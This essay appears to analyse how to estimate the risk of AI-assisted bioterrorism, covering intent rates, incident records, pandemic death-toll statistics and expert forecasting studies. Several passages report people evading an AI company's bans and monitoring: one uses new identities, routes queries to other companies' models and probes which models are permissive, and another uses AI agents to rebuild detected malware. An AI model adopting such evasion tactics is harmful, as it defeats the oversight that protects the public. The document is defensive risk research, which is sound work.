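The chance of going ten years without an attack is 99% at the bottom of the interval and 45% at the top. A decade without an attack would therefore lower the odds of the top value against the bottom value by a factor of only 2.2. Lowering them by a factor of 20 would take 38 years without an attack.

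If Righetti's uncertainty is lognormal, ten years without an attack would also narrow the whole interval only a little, from 80-fold to about 54-fold. The upper end would fall from 0.08 to about 0.05, and the lower end would barely change. Records from past decades cannot narrow the interval further, because Righetti already knew about them when he chose it. They are also less relevant, since far fewer people could have made a virus in 1990.

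A single attack during the decade would have a much larger effect, multiplying the odds of the top value against the bottom one by 36. Estimates of how often rare events happen fall slowly over years without one, but a single event can overturn them.

Attempts are more common than attacks, so researchers could learn more from them if attempts were observable. Righetti's rates imply about 26 attempts worldwide in ten years, while the much lower rate in his appendix, one person in a billion, implies about two. A complete count of attempts would easily distinguish between these, and a count of 26 would narrow the expected number to between 18 and 36.

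Nobody knows what share of attempts the authorities notice. The higher rate would lead to 1.3 known attempts in a decade on average if they notice 5%, and the lower rate would lead to 1.1 if they notice 50%. One known attempt is about equally likely in both cases, so the observer could not tell which rate was right without knowing the share noticed.

### What an AI company can see

AI companies may notice planning that never appears in police files or newspapers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. Anthropic knows of no private company that had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

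Two of the cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. A third involved a grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and the other two involved toxins. All the people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

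None of this gives an intent rate for lone attackers. Anthropic searched for links to state institutions, which Righetti's model excludes. It does not say how many users or conversations it searched to find the 35 efforts, so a rate can't be calculated. It also chose the published cases because they were notable and novel, so their share of all misuse is unknown.

Even the number of people is uncertain. In one case, a single account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so counting accounts would give too few people. In another, Anthropic banned the operator of a research platform, who regained access within days and was soon using new identities, so the same method would count one person several times. Some of the platform's traffic went through a service that kept no data, and the operator sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' models,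 where Anthropic could not see them.

Intent is even harder to count, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic argues that users who openly state a malicious purpose are often unsophisticated, while skilled ones make their requests look legitimate. If so, a count of openly malicious users would miss many of the people most likely to succeed. Scientists may also not know what their work is for. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

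False alarms would also distort any count of plotters. Suppose three of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack, the same rate that Righetti assumes for STEM graduates. If the company's monitor flags 90% of plotters and one in 100,000 other users, it would flag about 1,003 people in a year. With 30 plotters it would flag about 1,027, but the number of false alarms typically varies by about 32 from year to year by chance. The company could not tell from the total whether there were three plotters or 30.

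Human review helps if the company knows how often its reviewers are wrong. If they recognise 90% of the flagged plotters and misjudge 1% of the innocent users, 30 plotters would produce about 34 suspects, ten of them innocent. If they misjudge 3% instead, the same number of suspects would imply only about five plotters.

A search that finds no plotters can be more informative than one that produces a list of doubtful suspects. In this example, the monitor and the reviewers together catch 81% of plotters. If they found none in a year, the 95% upper limit would be 3.7 plotters among the 100 million users, or 0.037 per million. Righetti's interval for STEM graduates extends to 0.3 per million, so this result would exclude the part above 0.037. If the company caught only 10% of plotters, the limit would be 0.3 per million, and the search would exclude almost none of the interval.

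Authorised testers could measure the catch rate by imitating plotters on ordinary accounts without warning the reviewers. The result would hold only for behaviour the testers thought to imitate. It would also exclude plotters who prefer an open-weight model or no AI at all, because it would cover only the company's own users.

### Where incidents are common

Companies can count far more cases of cyber misuse than of biological misuse, which gives researchers much more material. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic selected the five biological cases because they were interesting, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how common each kind of misuse is.

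Changes in the rate of incidents are easier to detect when there are more incidents. If analysts compare two periods of equal length, incidents are independent, and the test has 80% power, they need about 23 incidents in the earlier period to detect a doubling and about 1,650 to detect a 10% increase. Fraud victims report that many quickly. But if Righetti's rates are right, researchers who could see every bioterrorism attempt in the world would need nine years of data from before AI and nine years from after it to detect a doubling.

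Cybercrime incidents are not independent, however, because one group can be responsible for many of them. One operation in Anthropic's report used a network of dating apps and more than 4,700 AI personas to hold conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. In another, a criminal broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which an analyst could count as one incident or about 200. If 50 gangs commit 10,000 crimes, the data will show fairly precisely how many crimes a gang commits, but they will cover only 50 gangs. One arrest could then remove hundreds of crimes from the next year's total.

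Under-reporting matters less if it is stable. If victims report one crime in ten every year, the recorded total is too low, but its growth rate is right. If the share rises to 15%, perhaps because of a new legal duty to report, recorded crime increases by half without any change in criminals' behaviour. Researchers can check for changes in reporting with surveys of randomly chosen people, which also pick up crimes nobody reported to the police. If 5% of adults lose money to fraud in a year, a survey of 10,000 would reach about 500 victims, but bioterrorists are too rare for a survey of any feasible size to reach one.

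Surveys miss victims who never realise they were deceived, and even those who do rarely know whether the criminal used AI. The dating apps, for example, advertised real people and mixed some in with the AI personas. Anthropic argues that investigators can no longer infer from a sophisticated attack that a sophisticated group carried it out. The company can see that criminals used its model, but not what they would have done without it. Modellers at SaferAI use expert estimates to fill this kind of gap.

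A comparison group can provide part of the answer. Suppose monthly reports of a fraud that AI makes much easier rise from 1,000 to 1,500, while reports of a similar fraud that gains little from AI rise from 1,000 to 1,300. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, AI increased the first fraud by about 15%, far less than the 50% in the raw figures. This estimate would be too high if criminals had moved from the second fraud to the first, so analysts also need to look at the total for both. Other changes over the same period affect that total more than they affect the comparison.

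### Private files and useful limits

Righetti thinks government files on foiled plots could help narrow the intent rate. These files may include interviews that show what a suspect wanted and how long they had worked towards it.

Even agencies with access to secret information can miscount cases. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) reported 114 investigations of weapons of mass destruction in a single year in the late 1990s. Carus found that figure hard to interpret, partly because American law counts ordinary bombs and grenades as weapons of mass destruction, although the FBI's director was apparently referring only to chemical, biological and nuclear cases. American intelligence had also completely overlooked Aum Shinrikyo, despite the cult's open hostility to the United States. Agencies may also not hear about plots that others have foiled. Righetti quotes a 2022 official assessment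 that state and local police have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have handled themselves.

Incomplete files could still narrow the estimate considerably. Suppose agencies in a country with 250 million adults review 20 years of records, find five qualifying plots and believe that they notice between a quarter and all of such plots. With a count of only five, chance leaves the underlying rate of detected plots uncertain by a factor of 5.3, and the uncertainty about detection spans a factor of four. Treating these as independent lognormal factors gives a combined range of about ninefold, compared with 100-fold for Righetti's intent rates for biologists and STEM graduates.

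If that ninefold range also applied to STEM graduates worldwide, the interval for the group's annual risk would shrink from 675-fold to about 160-fold. Knowing exactly how often they succeed in the laboratory would narrow it only to 215-fold. So a review of secret files, despite its gaps, could narrow the risk estimate more than the best possible uplift trial, provided the agencies are right about what they miss.

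The agencies could test those beliefs by comparing two lists of plotters. If the police know of 20 plotters, a separate source knows of 15, and five names are on both lists, then the police know a third of the people on the second list. If they also know a third of all plotters, there are about 60. This works only if being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. When an AI company passes names to the police, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low, so the agencies would have to compare the lists as they stood before any names were shared.

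Decision-makers may not need an exact intent rate. Harm is proportional to that rate, so a safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed half of Righetti's $100 billion in additional harm would pay for itself unless his rates were more than 50 times too high. An equally effective safeguard that cost $10 billion a year would pay for itself only if his rates were no more than five times too high, and his interval is too wide to be sure of that.

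Incident records are more useful for setting a lower limit on the number of people who would try than an upper one. Each verified case adds to the known minimum, and undiscovered cases can only increase it. An upper limit requires evidence about how many plotters escape notice. This favours cheap safeguards, because a modest lower limit is enough to justify them, while rejecting a safeguard on the ground that too few people would attack requires an upper limit.

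### Attackers who adapt

All these methods treat intent as fixed while researchers measure it. The objection is that terrorists and criminals, unlike storms and failing machines, respond to defences. Righetti cites works on whether numerical risk assessment suits terrorism at all, including a 2008 National Academies report and a 2011 article by Brown and Cox.

In some of Anthropic's cases, attackers adapted to defences. After the ban, the operator of the research platform tested whether sensitive biology questions were going to more permissive models, and the test failed if they reached Anthropic's. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware if they had. In both cases, a test of the old behaviour would have wrongly predicted the attackers' chance of success after the defence improved.

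A small example shows how this can distort a model's estimates. Ten attackers a year can choose between two methods, one with a 10% chance of success and the other with 8%. All of them choose the first, so one attack a year succeeds on average. A new defence then cuts the first method's chance of success to 5%. Successful attacks fall to 0.5 a year if attackers keep using the first method, but only to 0.8 if they all switch to the second.

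A model in which every attacker finds the best remaining method will tend to understate the value of a defence, because real attackers do not always find it. Carus found that terrorists and criminals had chosen biological agents of little or no value as weapons of war. Binder reports that most of the groups in the Maryland database lacked significant chemical or biological skills. Some people may also give up when they meet an obstacle, which would reduce the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

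Adaptation limits what past incidents can predict, because an attack rate from the 1990s reflects the defences and technology of that decade. An analyst who compares safeguards should estimate the number of attempts and the choice of method separately for each safeguard. Even when nobody can predict which method attackers will choose, the analyst can still put bounds on a safeguard's effect. In the example, the defence reduces successful attacks by between 20% and 50%, whatever mixture of the two methods the attackers choose, as long as the number of attackers does not grow. That range would be wrong if attackers had a third method that the analyst had left out, which is a practical concern because Carus's cases include unexpected agents.

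## Past disasters and the severity of the worst cases

Estimating total harm requires both the number of successful releases and the harm from each one. In Righetti's model, the harm from each release depends on the probability that it escalates (about 20%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 40%) and on deaths per epidemic (2.5 million, with an interval of 0.1 million to 10 million).

### Whether a release becomes an epidemic

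Outsiders cannot check the three probabilities behind the figure for escalation. Righetti relies heavily on private conversations with experts and shares further details only with some decision-makers, because those details could help an attacker. He also surveyed experts and forecasters, but gave their answers little weight. The answers on whether a suitable virus exists split into two clusters, and some respondents seem to have misunderstood the question.

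That split suggests that the interval of 10% to 40% leaves out the most likely value, which is zero. The probability of escalation is zero unless a suitable known virus exists. If one exists, the probability is 40%, which is the 50% chance that the attacker identifies it multiplied by the 80% chance that it then spreads widely. Righetti gives a 40% chance that such a virus exists, so his figures imply a 60% chance that the true value is zero and a 40% chance that it is 40%. The average is still 16%, so expected deaths do not change. The two cases may be less distinct than this, since some viruses might spread only under favourable conditions.

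### Where the 2.5 million comes from

Righetti compares three studies of deaths in natural epidemics. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) examines epidemics since 1600 and implies an average of 2.2 million deaths a year while an epidemic lasts. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) adjusts that work, partly by using only modern data, and lowers the average to 1.5 million. Righetti assumes that an epidemic lasts two years, so he doubles both figures to get deaths per epidemic. The third study covers twentieth-century influenza pandemics and implies about 20 million deaths per event.

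Without the influenza study, most of the averages lie between 1 million and 4.5 million. If Righetti also leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, these averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore seems to come from epidemics of almost unprecedented size.

His final interval runs from "Ebola (0.1M)" to an outbreak slightly smaller than Covid-19. The Ebola figure is too high, since *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 11,000 deaths for the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016, the largest Ebola outbreak in its table. Correcting the lower end to 11,000 would cut the median of a lognormal curve from 1 million deaths to about 330,000 but raise the mean only from 2.7 million to 2.8 million. Raising the upper end from 10 million to 100 million would instead increase the mean to about 29 million.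 The upper end therefore matters far more for expected deaths, which depend on the mean.

Righetti rates the evidence on deaths as high, though he acknowledges that there is no direct information on deliberate epidemics. The rating is reasonable for the toll of a typical epidemic, but too generous for the mean, which depends on outcomes that are rare or absent in the historical record.

A deliberate epidemic could also be more or less severe than a natural one. An attacker might choose the virus that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest, but would probably avoid the mildest ones. The people Righetti surveyed, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data imply.

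### What a few extreme events can tell

Statisticians often describe the largest disasters with a power law. If m is the smallest event the law covers, the chance that an event exceeds size x is:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^−α

The tail exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. At α = 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to expected harm, and the total is infinite if size has no limit. Larger ranges add more than smaller ones if α is below 1 and less if it is above 1, in which case expected harm is finite.

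The usual estimate of α has a standard error of about α/√n, where n is the number of extreme events. With an estimate of 1.2 from 20 events, the standard error is 0.27 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 1.73. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, so 20 events are too few to settle whether it is. With an estimate of 1.2, the interval would exclude 1 only if there were at least about 140 events. If the true value were 1.2, a researcher would need about 260 events to have an 80% chance of excluding 1.

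More research cannot give us that many pandemics to study. Cirillo and Taleb's table contains 25 epidemics since 429 BC that killed at least 200,000 people. Seven have begun since 1900, including Covid-19, which passed that death toll after they wrote. At that rate, reaching a total of 140 would take about 2,000 more years.

In practice the mean cannot be infinite, because no epidemic can kill more people than there are. If H is the world population, and the power law holds until it reaches H, the mean for any α other than 1 is:

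mean = m + m × [(H/m)^(1−α) − 1] ÷ (1 − α)

The table uses this formula for epidemics of at least 10,000 deaths, which is Righetti's threshold. It compares a limit of 8 billion deaths with an assumed limit of 100 million. The exponents include both ends of the interval above.

| Tail exponent | Mean deaths, limit of 100 million | Mean deaths, limit of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 610,000 | 2.7 million |
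| 1.0 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| 1.2 | 52,000 | 57,000 |
| 1.73 | 24,000 | 24,000 |

With an exponent of 1.2 or more, the limit hardly affects the mean. With an exponent of 0.67, the higher limit raises the mean more than fourfold, so most of the expected harm comes from events with more than 100 million deaths. Nobody knows whether the same power law continues up to the world population, though the population itself is known well enough.

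### Large terrorist attacks

There are far more terrorist attacks than pandemics to fit a curve to. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to test whether the September 11, 2001 attacks were a statistical fluke. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people, and drew thousands of random samples from the remaining events. They then fitted a curve to the largest attacks in each sample and calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the New York one.

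| Curve fitted to the largest attacks | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

The choice of curve changes the estimate threefold, and the data were not enough to tell which curve was right. The intervals for the fixed-start power law and the lognormal do not overlap, so reporting only one would leave out much of the uncertainty. The curves are close together over the range of recorded attacks, but the power law falls more slowly beyond it, so their estimates would differ more for an attack a hundred times as deadly.

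For all attacks together, the tail exponent is about 1.4 in the notation used here, which implies a finite mean. For international attacks alone it is 0.93, just below 1, which implies an infinite mean. Even with thousands of attacks in the data, whether the exponent implies a finite mean depends on which attacks an analyst groups together.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack of that size from 2012 to 2021. They put it at 4% to 12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% if there were 2,000, and 64% to 94% if there were 10,000. These forecasts assume that the size of each attack is independent of the others and that the underlying process stays the same. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) reports that statisticians who discussed Clauset and Woodard's paper questioned whether terrorist attacks meet those conditions.

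These results don't provide an estimate of deaths for Righetti's model, because most of the attacks in the database involved bombs, guns or fire, which harm only people within reach. Biological attacks were rare at every size. The study is more useful for showing that even a large database may leave the probability of its most extreme event uncertain by a factor of three.

### Twenty-five centuries of epidemics

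Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza account for 74% of the deaths in their table. They fitted a curve with a power-law tail to the 25 largest epidemics and estimated a tail parameter (1/α) of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. This puts α at about 0.62, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 1.67.

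The interval includes values above 1, so the data do not rule out a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb partly concede this in a footnote but prefer to treat the mean of the fitted curve as infinite. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) calls the exponent "patently lower than 1", a stronger claim than the standard error supports.

To test their result, they changed every death toll at random by up to 20% and repeated this 10,000 times. The tail parameter stayed above 1 every time and typically varied by only 0.10, so moderate errors in the historical death tolls would not overturn the estimate. The test does not address the larger problem that only 25 such epidemics have occurred, and a different set might easily have occurred instead.

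Because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale of deaths so that killing everyone corresponds to infinity. The recorded events hardly change, and even the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become only about 139 million. They fit a curve on the new scale, convert back, and report a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data.

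The 20.1 million figure appears to be a mistake, because their formula gives it only with the scale parameter for all 72 epidemics. With the value they estimated for the 25 largest, the formula gives about 57 million. Both figures are very uncertain. Varying the tail parameter across its 95% interval while keeping the scale fixed gives anything from 3 million to about 275 million deaths.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that a lognormal curve, which always has a finite mean, fits them equally well. A power law does about as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics. The estimated exponent also rises as the analyst restricts the data to larger epidemics, as expected if the true curve were lognormal.

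A finite mean can still be large. Corral's fitted curve has a mean of about 25 million deaths, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more than 8 billion people. Excluding those impossible events leaves a mean of about 11 million, of which roughly three quarters comes from epidemics worse than the Black Death. These means are new calculations from his published parameters. Whether the curve is a power law or a lognormal, most of the expected harm comes from events worse than any that have happened.

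The number of severe epidemics also depends on whether death tolls are adjusted for population growth. Five epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's table killed more than 10 million people, the top of Righetti's interval. If each epidemic in the table had killed the same share of today's population, 14 would have exceeded that figure. The Antonine plague of the second century, for example, would go from 7.5 million deaths to 283 million. But modern medicine would probably have prevented many of those deaths, so the adjusted figures may be too high for a present-day epidemic.

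Marani and colleagues allow for population by measuring an epidemic's intensity, defined as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's length. In a conference abstract, they put the yearly probability of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza at between 0.27% and 1.75%, depending on the period since 1600. In the published paper, they estimate that an epidemic this extreme now occurs once in 400 years on average, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years.

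That interval spans a factor of only 1.5, although the probability has changed more than sixfold over the centuries. The interval evidently describes how precisely the model fits the data, not how far conditions might change. Marani and colleagues expect that environmental change could raise the yearly probability up to threefold in the coming decades. Glennerster's slides for a talk on *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) explain that rare events require a long record, but over a long period developments such as antibiotics change how often they occur.

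The conference abstract also estimates that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur at least once in 12,000 years on average, if a vaccine took a year to arrive. That interval is nearly 30 times as long as the record used to fit the curve. The estimate follows from the fitted curve, but data from the past four centuries cannot show whether the curve still holds for pandemics that large.

### Parts of severity that researchers can study safely

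Deaths also depend on the response, and researchers can study much of that without handling a dangerous virus. The speed of vaccination is the best documented part. BFI's *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), a University of Chicago summary of work by Glennerster and colleagues, puts excess deaths from Covid-19 at 7 to 13 million. The world was short of vaccine for more than two years.

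Glennerster and colleagues estimate that enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards. They put the expected net gain at more than $500 billion.

Faster vaccination could save many more lives in an epidemic. Suppose an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, spread evenly over two years, and that vaccination stops all further deaths once it is complete. Finishing after 18 months would save about 600,000 people, while finishing after six months would save about 1.9 million. Vaccination would save fewer if most deaths came in an early wave. Governments can measure some of the delays in advance by timing practice runs in which they produce and deliver existing vaccines.

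Researchers can also study how quickly outbreaks are detected. If infections double every five days, raising the alarm 20 days earlier means the response begins with one sixteenth as many people infected. Health agencies can add simulated outbreaks to their surveillance data and record how long analysts take to notice them. They can also use stored samples from past outbreaks to check whether a new test would have raised the alarm sooner.

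For protective equipment, researchers can measure how well masks filter harmless particles and fit different faces. They can then randomly assign hospital staff to different types of mask during an ordinary influenza season and compare infection rates. The trial would also show how consistently staff wear their masks, which laboratory tests cannot show. Its results would have to be adjusted for a virus that spread differently.

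We can learn more from all these studies about moderate epidemics than about the worst ones. A vaccine factory that performs well in an exercise may not when a third of its workers are ill or afraid to come in. If countermeasures fail together in an extreme epidemic, they could reduce the typical toll considerably and still leave much of the expected harm.

### Experiments that would add to the risk

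Most of the remaining uncertainty about escalation concerns which viruses could spread among people. Researchers cannot release a virus to find out, and laboratory substitutes are less informative than they seem. Righetti cites a 2016 review by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which found that animal experiments cannot predict exactly how fast a virus would spread in a human outbreak.

Such experiments could also give attackers information they lack. Suppose researchers found out for certain whether a suitable known virus exists and published the answer. On Righetti's figures, there is a 60% chance that none exists, in which case escalation would be zero. If one does exist, attackers would know which virus to choose, and escalation would rise to 80%. The weighted average is 32%, twice the current 16%, so the study would double the expected harm while removing most of the uncertainty about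 escalation.

Righetti suggests that the effect on deaths could be larger still if AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus. In that scenario, he would raise the chance of escalation from 20% to 30% and deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

Defenders could use the same knowledge to develop a vaccine against the virus in advance. Secrecy might preserve part of that benefit, but secrets leak, and the experiment itself could cause an accident. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median biological-risk expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the median forecaster with a strong record expected 0.68. Better detection, masks and vaccine capacity help against many viruses, and developing them doesn't require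 creating a dangerous one.

Even discussing the worst cases can be hazardous. The tournament's organisers asked about catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens only in a separate survey, without written explanations, because they feared that participants would come up with dangerous ideas while arguing for their forecasts.

Modellers can use limits in place of the forbidden experiments. Escalation cannot exceed 100%, so Righetti's estimate of 20% can be at most five times too low. An analyst can run the model at 100% and see whether the decision changes, without anyone identifying a virus that would make that figure true. The limit on deaths per epidemic is much less useful, because the world population is more than 3,000 times his estimate of 2.5 million.

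## Expert judgement where data are missing

An analyst can set escalation to 100% to see whether a decision changes, but an estimate of expected harm needs a central value and an interval for every parameter. Where neither records nor experiments supply these, modellers use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' numerical judgements and how uncertain they are about them. Righetti used it for perseverance, the intent rate and escalation, among other parameters.

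### Turning opinions into numbers

Elicitation starts with a question that every expert reads the same way. If a researcher asks how likely a serious biological attack is, each expert must decide what counts as serious. A checkable question states the event, the threshold and the period. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

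People can interpret even a carefully worded question differently. When Righetti asked whether a known virus could cause an epidemic, some respondents gave probabilities above 95% and cited Covid-19 as proof, although a past pandemic strain would not necessarily cause a new pandemic today. Others seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures. Part of the spread in their answers therefore came from different readings of the question.

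Experts should also give a range. In a common format, they state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the first and last form a 90% interval. For its model of ransomware attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a variant meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the true value lay within the range. The researchers fitted a curve to the four numbers.

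Experts answered in two rounds. They first made estimates alone and wrote down their reasons, then discussed their differences in an online workshop, and finally gave new estimates in private. The discussion lets people correct mistakes and share evidence, and answering in private makes it harder for a confident or senior person to sway the rest.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put an annual risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is almost the same. The ordinary average is 2.3%, more than seven times the median, and 2 of those 2.3 percentage points come from the expert who said 10%.

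Whether to use the mean or the median of experts' estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If each expert has a different theory and the theories are equally likely to be true, the chance of the event is the mean of their estimates. If they are all making rough estimates of the same quantity, the median is usually safer because one careless answer cannot dominate it. With rare catastrophes, it's often unclear why the experts disagree, so analysts should report both figures. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes mainly medians. Murray and colleagues instead give each expert's whole distribution equal weight, so one expert with very high estimates can raise their overall estimate considerably.

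Analysts can also give more weight to experts who have been accurate before. In the best-known method, which Roger Cooke developed, experts answer additional questions to which the analyst knows the answers. Experts gain weight if their intervals are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they claim.

It takes many such questions to tell good experts from bad ones. Suppose one expert's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time and another's only 70% of the time. On 12 questions, the first has a 97% chance of missing three or fewer, and the second has a 49% chance. If three or fewer misses counted as a pass, passing would be fairly weak evidence that an expert was the better of the two. The test questions must also resemble the real one, and there are no past AI-assisted epidemics to ask about.

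### Forecasts that depend on what AI can do

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumptions about AI and then under each of 13 assumptions. The table gives the median expert's answers to four of these questions.

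| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. Most respondents expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team on the virology test when the institute and SecureBio gave it the test in April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second threshold, on long written questions about biological threats.

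If the condition was already true, the median expert's own answers seem to put the risk at 1.5%, not 0.3%. That conclusion is too quick. Someone asked to imagine AI passing the test by early 2026 may infer that all of AI is advancing faster than expected, and raise the risk for that reason. The early pass may instead show that the test was easier than the experts thought. The table offers some support for this, because the experts gave a higher risk for success on a test than for half of all non-experts being able to make a virus, which is a far more direct step towards an attack. (The gap between 1.5% and 1.25% may also be noise.)

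A later survey by the institute, part of its study of the Active Site trial, provides a rough check. It asked 77 people about outbreaks in 2028, after o3 had passed the virology test, and their median was again 0.3%. The definition of an outbreak was slightly broader and the respondents may have been different people, but they evidently did not treat the pass as a reason for a fivefold higher estimate. This is a reason to be wary of putting a conditional forecast straight into a model once the condition comes true.

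Encouragingly, the experts judged that safeguards would remove about 90% of the rise from 0.3% to 1.25%, or 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points. But this estimate covers several measures together. The experts assumed that governments required leading models to stay closed, that companies protected those models against jailbreaks, and that major economies made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Keeping leading models closed removes most of the problem of misusers switching to an open-weight model. The 90% is therefore not an estimate of the effect of one company's safeguard today, and it does not show how much of the reduction came from DNA screening.

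### What one trial taught 77 forecasters

Researchers rarely measure how much a study changes expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute did so for the Active Site trial by surveying 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known and again about three months later. In the first round, respondents forecast the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

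| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though the Forecasting Research Institute did not test that explanation.

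The ranking is weak evidence about who forecasts best. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples that the institute redrew from its data. All the groups guessed too high, so the most sceptical one would have ranked first whether or not it had more skill. In the 2025 survey, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI, expecting it to pass the virology test years later than it did. The two surveys suggest that people underestimated AI's progress on written tests and overestimated its help in the laboratory.

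After learning the results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.6% of the time, so the trial results probably lowered respondents' estimates.

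The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The institute's text gives a first-round median of 0.3% for all 77 people, but according to a footnote, one of its charts shows 0.2% for the same group. If 0.2% is right, the choice of respondents matters about as much as the trial. A fall of one third is also small compared with the original disagreement. The middle half of the first-round forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

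To find out what results would have changed opinion more, the institute asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median risk estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A tenfold rise in the success rate therefore raised the estimate a little more than fourfold.

Both answers fit a simple model in which about a third of the risk is proportional to novices' success and the rest does not depend on it. This division is plausible because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by states or trained scientists. If it is right, a trial of novices, however large, can inform estimates of only part of this risk.

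The hypothetical answers can also be compared with how much respondents actually changed their forecasts. The median respondent had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, then learned that 5.2% had. In the hypothetical answers about a repeat trial, respondents put the risk 2.3 times higher if 25% succeeded than if 5% did, but their actual forecasts fell only by a factor of 1.5. Respondents had some reason to react less, since the trial tested models from 2025 and the risk question concerned 2028. They still expected modest progress, with median forecasts of 7% success for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

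### Learning or conformity

Forecasts of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second round than in the first. The institute suggests that additional information led respondents to agree more. But respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, and the effects of the two cannot be separated in the data.

Conformity alone could narrow the range of estimates a lot. If everyone moved halfway towards the median on a logarithmic scale, a 200-fold range would shrink to 14-fold and the median would not change, even if no one had learned anything about viruses or terrorists. The actual range narrowed greatly and the median fell slightly, which looks like a mixture of conformity and some learning from the trial. If the 12 people who did not return held unusually extreme views, their absence could also have narrowed the range.

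A respondent who learns that 76 other informed people disagree with them has reason to move towards the others' forecasts, and their revised forecast may well be better. But an analyst who already has all 77 original forecasts gains nothing from these revisions, because the respondents are only reacting to forecasts the analyst can already see.

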